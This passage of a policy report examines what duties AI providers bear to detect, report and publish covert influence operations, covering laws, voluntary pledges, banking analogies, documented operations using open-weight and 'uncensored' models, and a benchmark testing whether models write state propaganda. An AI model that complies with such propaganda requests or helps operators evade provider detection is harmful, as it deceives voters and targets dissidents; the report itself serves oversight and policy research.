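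Senate negotiators were also drafting a duty of care for AI developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of some models. No text had been published by mid-September, but one of the negotiators, Ted Cruz, described the risks as biological or nuclear. The draft would override state AI laws. A House draft from June would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Overriding California's and New York's laws would not reduce the public's protection against influence operations, since neither law covers them, but it could stop other states from passing laws that do.

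### Other countries

Britain's Online Safety Act makes foreign interference a "priority" offence, so search services and services that let users share content must assess and counter it. A front organisation that forges letters for a foreign state could well be committing that offence. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share content with one another. The Act mostly doesn't cover text that a user drafts in a private chat, although the government said in February 2026 that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. The Act doesn't require a provider to report each influence operation it finds.

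Canada has no equivalent. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, and its foreign influence registry puts the duty to register on people who act for a foreign state. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies with the largest models to assess risks and have a system for handling safety incidents, but it doesn't specifically address influence operations. Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act lets the government order internet services to hand over information about a suspected campaign, so a provider might have to answer questions about a case it had no duty to report.

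China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, contain the most direct duty. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, Article 14 requires it to warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The usefulness of a duty to report illegal influence depends on how the law defines what is illegal. The Chinese rules would probably require DeepSeek to report a foreign front organisation that forged a Chinese ministry's letters. They are very unlikely to require it to report a Chinese police bureau for attacking a Japanese politician, and they could require it to report a dissident whose writing the state considers illegal.

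### Voluntary promises

The laws don't cover most influence operations, so providers' own promises have mattered more in practice. Companies have kept these promises unevenly, and many were too vague to check.

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. One was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, which could include influence operators' methods. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

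These scores measure disclosure better than conduct, because a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got a zero. They also provide little information about influence operations, because the questions cover information sharing and reports on a model's risks but not whether a company publishes cases of misuse. Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

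In the Munich accord of February 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, X and other companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections and tell the public how they were doing so. But the accord covered only audio, video and images that faked candidates or officials or misled people about how to vote. It didn't cover text, so it wouldn't have applied to most of the comments and articles in the published cases, or to a forged letter about something other than voting.

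OpenAI went beyond the accord with its October 2024 report, which included operations that used text. Anthropic published its first influence case in April 2025, after the election year, in a report dated March. The Brennan Center reviewed the accord in early 2025 and found that the companies' own accounts gave too little detail to judge how well they had kept it. The accord ended with the 2024 elections and had no penalty for companies that did nothing.

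OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies forbid customers from running covert influence operations. These rules give a provider grounds to ban users who break them but don't require it to look for such users. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks, and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. That made sense for risks that come from ordinary writing rather than a new capability, but it also means the framework doesn't cover OpenAI's work on influence operations.

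California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but not a promise to investigate influence operations. If a company publicly claimed to investigate them and didn't, the FTC could in principle treat the claim as deceptive, but a company that makes no such claim avoids that risk.

### How the test case fares

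The table applies each instrument to the forged letters. It assumes that the provider isn't relying on any exemption for open-weight models.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Must the provider look for such cases? | Must it report this one to an authority? | Must it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Only as part of assessing systemic risk | Arguable, if the forgery broke a fundamental-rights law | No |
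| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms, by methods it chooses | Arguable, within 15 days | No |
| Digital Services Act | Binding on ChatGPT from January 2027 | A yearly risk assessment, at least for search | No | A general assessment, not the case |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No | No | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | No | Only if the Commerce Department adds such cases | No |
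| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Coons–Britt bill | Bill | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps, depending on what it makes companies disclose |
| Senate duty of care | Draft | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | A risk assessment for search and shared content | No | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | Only as part of general risk management | No | No |
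| China, generative AI rules | In force | General duties on illegal content | Only if the forgery is illegal under Chinese law and the service is public in China | No |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | No | A general promise to share information | No |
| Munich accord | Ended with the 2024 elections | Only for fake audio, video and images | No | Only its general approach |

Most of these instruments do not cover the forgery because they define an incident by its physical or financial harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also uses an "effects-based" definition, which works well for a death or a power cut but badly for influence operations, whose effects investigators can rarely measure. Lowering California's threshold from 50 casualties to five would still leave out the forgery. To cover it, a definition would have to depend on what the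 operators did, such as hiding a state's role while using forged documents.

The deadlines have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what the company knows or believes. California's period starts when the developer discovers an incident, the Code's starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the Moran bill's starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. If a legislature simply added influence operations to one of these lists, a company with twenty investigators would have to file reports and face questions about them, while a company with none could truthfully say it had nothing to report.

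## What duties providers should bear

OpenAI and Anthropic look for covert influence operations voluntarily. Either could stop at any time, and outsiders might not notice for months. Legislators could require some of this work, but they would have to decide whether providers must search for operations or only disclose the ones they find, and who should receive the results.

### The arguments for and against

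The best argument for a duty is that a provider is often the only party outside an operation that can read the operator's instructions. It can also act quickly, because closing an account takes minutes, while a social network has to track down forty invented residents one at a time. The provider also earns money from the operators' subscriptions. Even if that is only a few hundred dollars, a business should be responsible for foreseeable harm from what it sells. Without a duty, that harm is left to the voters whom operators deceive and the people they impersonate.

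*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts on who was responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. Providers can clearly do something about influence operations, but it is less clear that their failure to act is what lets the harm happen, because a banned operator can switch to another model or write the posts by hand. The survey also can't settle who *should* act, since it only collects opinions.

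Anthropic already accepts part of the argument. It wrote in September 2026 that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". A legal duty would matter most for companies that don't share this view.

The first objection to a duty to detect influence operations is that it would require surveillance. Providers would have to compare the private conversations of people who are almost all innocent. Customers can leave a company that does this by choice, but they would have nowhere to go if the law required it of every company. Many of the conversations would also be about politics. A campaign volunteer who wants forty versions of a slogan might not ask for them if she thought the request could end up in a government file.

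Companies would also have to judge political movements they barely know. Someone in San Francisco might have to decide whether a group in rural Bangladesh is a party's youth wing or a front for a foreign ministry. Investigators already make such judgements, but a legal duty would give governments more opportunity to influence what they decide. A company with a few dozen employees may also be unable to afford the work.

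Most of these objections apply to searching for operations. They have much less force against a duty to disclose an operation the provider has already found, because its staff have read the conversations by then. A duty to disclose therefore needs much less justification than a duty to search.

### How banks and online services report their customers

American law already requires private companies in two fields to report their customers. Banks must watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Online services must report child sexual abuse material they know about, but they don't have to search for it.

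| | Banks | Online services |
|---|---|---|
| Must they look? | Yes, and they must verify who their customers are | No |
| Trigger | Transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve crime or have no apparent lawful purpose | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material or certain related crimes |
| Deadline | 30 days after detection, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | As soon as reasonably possible |
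| Recipient | The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police |
| Volume | About 4.6 million in fiscal 2023, from financial firms of all kinds | About 20.5 million in 2024 |

The banking system's best-known failure is defensive over-reporting, where banks file reports mainly to protect themselves. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for a 2018 study. In one year, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, only 4% of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2020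 that more than 72% of the relevant staff at six law enforcement agencies had used reports that banks file under the same law.

Penalizing providers only for failing to report predictably leads them to over-report. Suppose a report costs $1,000 to file, the fine for failing to report a real case is $1 million, and the regulator discovers one such failure in ten. The expected fine for not reporting is then $100,000 multiplied by the chance that the case is real. A provider that considers only money will report anything with more than a 1% chance of being real, so most of its reports could be wrong.

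Banks close the accounts of customers who look risky, such as charities working in war zones, because keeping them isn't worth the trouble. An AI provider could close the accounts of exile groups and political consultants for the same reason. Even heavy penalties don't guarantee good monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

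The child-protection law has the opposite weakness, because a company that doesn't look for abuse material has little to report. In 2023 Apple filed 267 reports, while Meta's services filed more than 30 million. Differences between their users can't plausibly explain a gap that large. It arose mainly because Meta scanned for such material on a huge scale, while Apple mostly didn't.

Innocent people get reported under this system too. In 2021, Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore his account. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police struggled to decide which reports to investigate first, partly because many companies left out basic details.

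AI companies already take part in this system. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI explained in an earlier report that it may file several reports about the same user or file, so the total isn't a count of offenders. Still, it shows that a large provider can handle mandatory reporting on this scale.

Influence operations are much harder to report this way. Software can match an abusive image to known files, but a post about harbour fees is legal, and the only objectionable thing is that its source is concealed. Bank monitoring is a closer comparison because it also looks for patterns in activity that may be innocent. But banks are forbidden to tell the customer or the public that they have filed a report. Copying this secrecy rule into law for providers would end public threat reports, which are currently the main benefit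 of their investigations.

### Five levels of duty

One option is to impose **no duty**, which is roughly the position in the United States today. This places no burden on providers, but everyone else depends on their goodwill. If Anthropic hadn't chosen to publish the for-hire case of March 2025 in detail, OpenAI might never have recognised the network as its own "A2Z" case. Without a duty, openness also puts companies at a disadvantage, since only those that publish cases get headlines about propagandists using their products.

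**Providers should publish what they find.** If Anthropic banned the former Sputnik Moldova editor in December 2025, the earliest possible date, a 90-day deadline would have made it publish the case by March 2026 instead of September. That would still have been after the Moldovan election. Rules on what reports must contain would have made OpenAI state how many accounts it banned in the Burke Institute case, and when. The main drawbacks are a few weeks of staff time per case and the risk of teaching operators what gave them away. Companies that publish nothing today would have to disclose their cases or state that they had found none.

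**Providers should report what they find to an authority.** Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed Chinese police were running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" campaign against dissent. In October 2025, a user had asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI published the case in late February 2026, after Japan's general election on 8 February. OpenAI may have warned the Japanese government privately, but a duty to notify within 15 days of confirming the operation could have guaranteed a warning before the vote.

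That benefit depends on the report reaching the right government. An American law would probably require providers to send it to an American agency, which might take weeks to pass it to the Japanese government or decide not to. The authority also needs staff who can assess what it receives. They could manage a few dozen well-documented reports a year, but not a flood of reports that providers file just to protect themselves.

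**Providers should maintain reasonable detection.** OpenAI and Anthropic already employ investigators, so this duty would change little there. It would matter at the providers their banned users move to. If the "A2Z" operator had used a provider with no investigators instead of Claude, it could have continued undetected. Ten investigators at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, which is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 25% for one that earns $10 million. The larger drawback is the loss of privacy, because more companies would be comparing their customers' conversations.

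**Providers could verify customers' identity**, as American banks do when they collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. If Anthropic had required an identity document for every account, the Bangladeshi operator would have needed 28 other people's documents to open his 29 accounts, because reusing one document would have exposed him immediately. But LKM Company is a real advertising agency and would presumably have passed the check. The Iranian officials might have borrowed foreign documents, as they used foreign phone numbers. Many Iranian dissidents would have lost access.

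Checks for everyone would also be expensive. Checking 100 million users at $1.50 each would cost $150 million, and the provider would then hold identity records that thieves would want. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification. Checking only resellers and customers who send large volumes through an API would avoid much of these problems. It is also feasible, since OpenAI began requiring some API customers in 2025 to verify themselves with a government ID before using certain models. In January 2024, the American government proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

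Of the five duties, publication seems to offer the most benefit for the effort required, because it uses work that investigators have already done. It should be paired with at least a modest detection duty, or companies could avoid publishing by not looking for operations. Identity checks for ordinary users would place a heavy burden on innocent people and would stop mostly careless operators.

### Telling the police and telling the public

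In 2026 Canada debated whether providers should have a different duty, to tell the police about dangerous users. That February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself, according to The Canadian Press's *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without telling the police.

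OpenAI's vice president of global policy defended the original decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, writing that an automated system had detected the account and that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence (O'Leary, 2026). Roughly a dozen employees had looked at the activity, and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI had also argued that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

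It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Israel National News, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A referral would have given them one new fact, that she had spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT.

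OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria by the time of the letter. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account under the new rules. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon asked OpenAI in March to review every message it had flagged in the past year. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that OpenAI did not specifically confirm that it would apply the new standard to old cases.

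The dispute then moved to the courts. In September, British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California for not notifying the police (Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026)). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

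OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. The count also doesn't show how many referrals were justified. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. More referrals need more reviewers, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content it has to read.

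Telling the police makes sense when one identifiable person may soon hurt someone. Officers can visit that person, but they need a name and address within hours. Publishing the case would be cruel to a troubled teenager and would help nobody. Publishing makes more sense for an influence operation run from Moscow. Canadian police can't visit the operators, but readers can discount the posts once they know the operation wrote them. Readers don't need any user's name for that, and the information is still useful weeks later.

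A mistaken police referral can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, while a mistaken public report can discredit a genuine political movement. Police referrals therefore need a high threshold and strict confidentiality, and public reports need checkable evidence and a right of reply, so a law that simply told providers to "report misuse" would be wrong for at least one of them.

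Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, opposed lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He warned that it would encourage companies to monitor everything their customers write. He proposed that companies publish their criteria for escalating a case and the number of users they report each year. His argument is persuasive for influence operations, where public information is the main remedy, but weaker for a threatened school shooting, which annual statistics won't prevent.

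House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a government bill that had its first reading in June, combines the two approaches. It would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when companies should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Companies behind large chatbots would also have to publish any criteria they use for such referrals and how many they made. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each case. The bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

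Bill C-34 would do little about influence operations. Its seven kinds of harmful content include hatred and incitement to violence, but not political deception. Social networks would have to label content that automated accounts had amplified, but only if it fell into one of those categories. Accredited researchers could request some company data, but not the content of chatbot conversations. In December 2026 the bill was still in committee, and members expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

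### Objections to a legal duty

**A compelled search may be a government search.** The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by private companies. But if a law orders a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that railways ran under federal rules, including tests that the rules allowed but didn't require, and found the tests reasonable. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as part of the government, or its agent, when it opened a user's email.

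American courts have generally accepted scans for child abuse material because companies run them voluntarily. The usual penalty for an unlawful search is that prosecutors can't use the evidence at trial. This would rarely matter for an influence operator in St Petersburg, who is unlikely to be tried in the United States, but it could matter a great deal for other crimes. For example, if a law required providers to search all conversations for propaganda and the search also found evidence of child abuse, the defendant could try to have that evidence excluded.

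A detection duty carries less legal risk if it covers staffing, procedures and the handling of credible tips and lets the company decide which conversations to examine. Some risk remains, because *Skinner* suggests that even strong official encouragement could cause legal problems. Canada faces a similar question. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved.

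**Requiring providers to publish their findings may violate free speech.** The First Amendment protects companies from some orders to speak. The government can more easily require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, a test from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. A finding that a government ran an influence operation may not meet this test because, though it may be factual, it is usually controversial.

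Two court decisions on disclosure laws are especially relevant. Maryland responded to Russian interference by passing a law that required websites to publish details of political advertisements, but in 2019 a federal appeals court blocked the state from enforcing it against news publishers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. California later agreed not to enforce those parts.

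An American publication duty should therefore cover facts such as dates, numbers of accounts and domain names. It shouldn't require a company to define disinformation or accuse a government. Congress could also have providers report to an agency that publishes the findings in its own name. That would still compel companies to speak, but courts are used to companies filing factual reports with regulators. It would also give officials more control over what the public learns. European lawmakers have more legal freedom to require companies to publish directly.

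The definition of an influence operation raises another free-speech problem. The Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that Ohio couldn't punish a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A duty that covered everyone who writes about politics anonymously would cover people like her. The definition should require more than anonymity, such as one operator controlling several fake personas.

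**A duty to report may discourage providers from looking for what they would have to report.** Apple's 267 reports show how this can happen. A provider could also avoid reporting by recording its bans as "spam" without investigating who was behind the accounts. Legal protection for good-faith mistakes would help, because investigators could then report uncertain findings without inviting a lawsuit. A duty to detect operations would address the problem more directly, but the more searching the law requires, the stronger the Fourth Amendment objection becomes. Auditors could reduce the need for compulsory searching by checking a sample of the spam bans for operations the provider had missed.

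**Governments could use a reporting duty to demand reports on their critics.** They can already ask providers for users' data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files and disclosed data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026, it received 146. A reporting duty is more dangerous than these requests because the company would identify people without an official first naming a suspect.

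A democratic law can limit this danger at home if it defines influence operations by their methods and requires reports to go to a body independent of ministers. But it can't stop an authoritarian government from passing its own version and citing the democratic law as a precedent. Providers would then have to refuse some of that government's demands or leave the country. This is a serious drawback, although such governments seldom need a foreign precedent to pursue their critics.

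A related worry is that companies will punish lawful users to protect themselves. MediaPolicy.ca describes this fear about Bill C-34 as "censorship-by-proxy". Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* makes a similar argument about the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue. Epoch Times is hostile to the bill, but its point about incentives is sound. Large fines for missing influence operations would also push providers to punish lawful users.

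**Small providers may be unable to comply.** A ten-person company can't staff an investigations team in twenty languages. But if the law exempted small providers completely, influence operators could move to them. Small providers could instead be required to respond to credible tips and keep the relevant records, while larger companies and researchers did most of the detecting. Several small providers could also share a team of investigators, as long as the team didn't pool their customers' conversations.

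### A sample duty

The draft below takes these objections into account. The numbers are starting points for debate, since nobody has tested a duty like this.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Companies that run a general-purpose model for others, through an app or an API, and have over 10 million monthly users or $100 million in yearly revenue from it. Smaller companies must act on credible tips and report what they confirm. |
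| What counts | One operator uses several false identities, or a front organisation, to influence politics or public opinion while hiding who is behind the effort. One person writing under a pseudonym doesn't count. |
| Trigger | After a person has reviewed the evidence, the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that such an operation used its model. |
| Deadline | Three days to warn people in danger and the distribution platforms. Fifteen days to notify an independent public body. Ninety days to publish, with one 90-day extension if that body agrees. If the operation targets a vote due sooner, the provider publishes the proven false identities before it. |
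| Content | Dates, number of accounts, how the provider found them, evidence and confidence for each claim about who was responsible, reach, indicators, who has received a warning, and what remains unknown. |
| Safeguards | No general search of all conversations. No prompts in bulk without a court order. No names of private individuals in public reports. Notice to banned users and a chance to appeal, once this is safe. |
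| Reasonable detection | Trained staff, a first review of credible tips within ten working days, human review before a ban, coverage of the main languages of the service, and yearly tests whose results go to an auditor. |
| Penalties | Fines for ignoring credible tips, hiding confirmed cases or misleading the auditor. No fine for missing an operation despite reasonable efforts, or for an honest mistake. |

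The duty to report starts with a confirmed finding, because a lower threshold such as "suspicion" would lead providers to file reports just to protect themselves. A provider could try to avoid reporting by never finishing its reviews, so the detection test sets a deadline for starting them and gives the auditor access to unfinished cases. The test would apply to the provider's procedures and wouldn't require a fixed detection rate, because a provider could raise its rate by banning innocent people.

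Suppose that on 1 March a provider confirms the port campaign described earlier. By 4 March it must send the names of the forty invented residents to the social networks. By 16 March it must tell the independent body that a marketing firm ran these personas. The public report is due by 30 May, and it names the foreign ministry only if the provider has evidence that the ministry paid or directed the firm. If the referendum on the lease were on 20 March, voters would have to learn before the vote that the forty residents weren't real.

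The independent body could be an electoral commission or a regulator whose head can't be dismissed at will by ministers. It shouldn't be a police force or an intelligence agency. In a country with no such body, the provider could notify an established research organisation and publish on the same schedule. In the American version, the agency would probably need to publish the findings, and the rule on evidence about who was responsible would need particularly careful drafting after *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

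### Which choices depend on values

More data won't settle how much privacy innocent users should give up to expose a covert campaign, or whether anonymous access to AI is worth preserving when some of the people who benefit are propagandists. Legislators also have to decide whether a foreign government's operation deserves stricter treatment than a domestic party's operation that uses the same methods. The draft treats them alike because both deceive voters, but someone who cares mainly about national sovereignty could reasonably disagree.

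How to weigh missing an operation against wrongly accusing someone is partly a question of values, but nobody can apply their answer without knowing how often each happens. Test campaigns could show how often providers miss operations, and honest accounts that resemble operators' could show how often they ban people wrongly. A detection duty would add little at companies whose voluntary investigations already found 80% of test campaigns, but the case for one would be much stronger if they found only 10%.

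A provider could also test whether identity checks work by introducing them for large API customers in some countries first and seeing whether fewer banned operators return there than elsewhere. It is harder to measure whether publication reduces an operation's influence, but researchers could at least compare how long operators' social media accounts stay active after quick and delayed public reports. If a legislature passed the draft, it could make the law expire after three years unless renewed, so that lawmakers would have to look at these results before deciding whether to keep it.

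## What happens when operators use open-weight models

The draft duty covers companies that run a model for other people, so it doesn't apply when operators download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Outsiders have documented very few cases of this, and have learned of them only through operators' mistakes, leaked documents and operators' own statements.

### How outsiders found the known cases

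The strongest evidence concerns CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 300 new CopyCop sites between January and September 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets in countries such as France, Germany and the United States. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the US Treasury, the GRU also paid for the servers that run his AI models.

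Several clues suggest that Dougan runs the models himself. In February 2025, an article on one of the fake American sites included the model's reply to its instructions, which listed a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. A month later, a web address tied to Dougan showed the login page of Open WebUI, a program people often use to chat with models on their own servers. Footage from an interview he gave to French television showed a script that called Ollama, which runs models locally. Dougan had also told a meeting in Moscow that he wanted articles from the state news agency TASS to retrain an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. An "uncensored" model is one that someone has altered so that it seldom refuses requests.

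None of these clues would prove much alone, but together they make a strong case that he hosted the model himself. Which model he used is much less certain. Recorded Future named two uncensored versions of the smallest Llama 3 model, mainly because they were popular and their knowledge cutoff of March 2023 was close to the one in the article.

The evidence about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, comes from leaked documents that researchers at Vanderbilt University discussed in August 2025. The documents describe a system for profiling people from their social media posts and writing messages for a network of invented personas, reportedly with DeepSeek's models. GoLaxy denied building such a network. Even if the documents are genuine, they are stronger evidence that the company designed this system than that it ran it.

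Sellers and operators can also exaggerate their independence from commercial AI providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Xanthorox, a tool marketed to criminals as "self-hosted AI", actually ran on commercial products, including Google's Gemini. An operator's claim to run its own models therefore needs supporting evidence, such as Dougan's login page.

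### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The remaining case is the campaign against Takaichi described earlier. It came to light because a user with links to Chinese law enforcement, who apparently had access to open-weight models, also asked ChatGPT for help with the plan in mid-October 2025. Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

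Besides the fake emails from foreign residents, the six-part plan called for negative comments about Takaichi and posts that used the cost of living to stir up pressure online. Operators would also accuse her of far-right leanings, encourage anger about American tariffs to draw attention away from China, and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report that covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. The user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for help and had launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont".

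OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found it in small quantities on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, often on accounts created in late October. In November similar accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the phrase, and some began criticising Takaichi in English for suggesting that Japan might help Taiwan if China attacked. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. Pixiv listed four of one account's five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI didn't identify the model behind them.

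Hardly anyone saw the campaign. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no version of the YouTube video had more than four. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". One claimed that 300 people in a single province worked on it. Another said that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. A monthly report said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and experimenting with a model does not necessarily mean using it in an operation.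 Nothing in the case shows that either language model wrote posts about Takaichi.

ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the campaign, though it may have delayed it by up to two weeks or made it slightly worse, since a good Japanese writer, human or AI, would probably have caught the awkward hashtag. The operators didn't depend on ChatGPT. The user claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America had reported similar posts in 2023.

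The platforms that removed the accounts probably damaged the campaign more than the refusal did. But a refusal might have mattered more to someone working alone, without 300 colleagues or a stock of fake accounts.

OpenAI learned the hashtag only because the user still had access two weeks after the refusal. But ChatGPT also edited the user's reports about the harassment of dissidents, which is a drawback of leaving such an account open.

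### Are open models good enough?

Open-weight models are good enough for most of the writing in the published cases. The best ones were some months behind the best closed models in late 2026, but even in 2024, comments, translations and rewritten news articles didn't need the best model. If Recorded Future is right, CopyCop filled hundreds of sites using a model small enough to run on a gaming computer.

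Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories regularly reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and have reached Category Five. The company sells tools for tracking such networks, so it has some interest in stressing their reach. The stories that spread were mostly fake interviews, forged documents and deepfakes that influencers promoted. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried CopyCop's original stories or appeared on social media. The rest published rewritten news, which helps a fake outlet look established even if nobody reads the articles.

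The small model left stray text in some articles, including notes that the source text was unclear and failed attempts to produce the data format that the website needed. Altering a model to remove refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which may explain some of these mistakes. Recorded Future (2024) had earlier used similar stray text to work out the likely prompts behind CopyCop's articles. Better open models will probably leave less of it.

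Experiments on persuasion also suggest that closed models have only a small advantage in influence operations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experimental settings. In a 2025 study of about 26,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared political messages from 24 models. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. However, participants in such experiments are given the messages to read, while an operator first has to get people to look at them.

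Closed models probably have a larger advantage in building software and running long tasks. The Malaysian election platform described earlier needed someone to write and maintain a complicated system. A gap of a few months could matter for work like this, but it also means an open model should be able to do the same work fairly soon.

### What InfoOps Bench measured

Open models also tend to refuse less often, according to *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026), which tested whether 17 models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The benchmark collects about a million articles and posts a week from state media, officials' accounts and covert outlets that have already been attributed. It extracts claims that would do harm if people believed them, drops those that a fact-checking model rates as true, and samples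 50 new ones each week.

Each model receives four versions of a request for each claim. The simplest asks for a post, while the most elaborate tells the model to act as a news influencer or a campaigner. None mentions where the claim came from or whether it is true. Another model then judges whether the response repeats the claim, makes it worse, softens it or leaves it out. The first two count as compliance. The judge agreed with human reviewers on whether a response complied 92.3% of the time.

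| Models tested | Open-weight family? | Complied with state-linked claims | Complied with harmless political claims |
|---|---|---|---|
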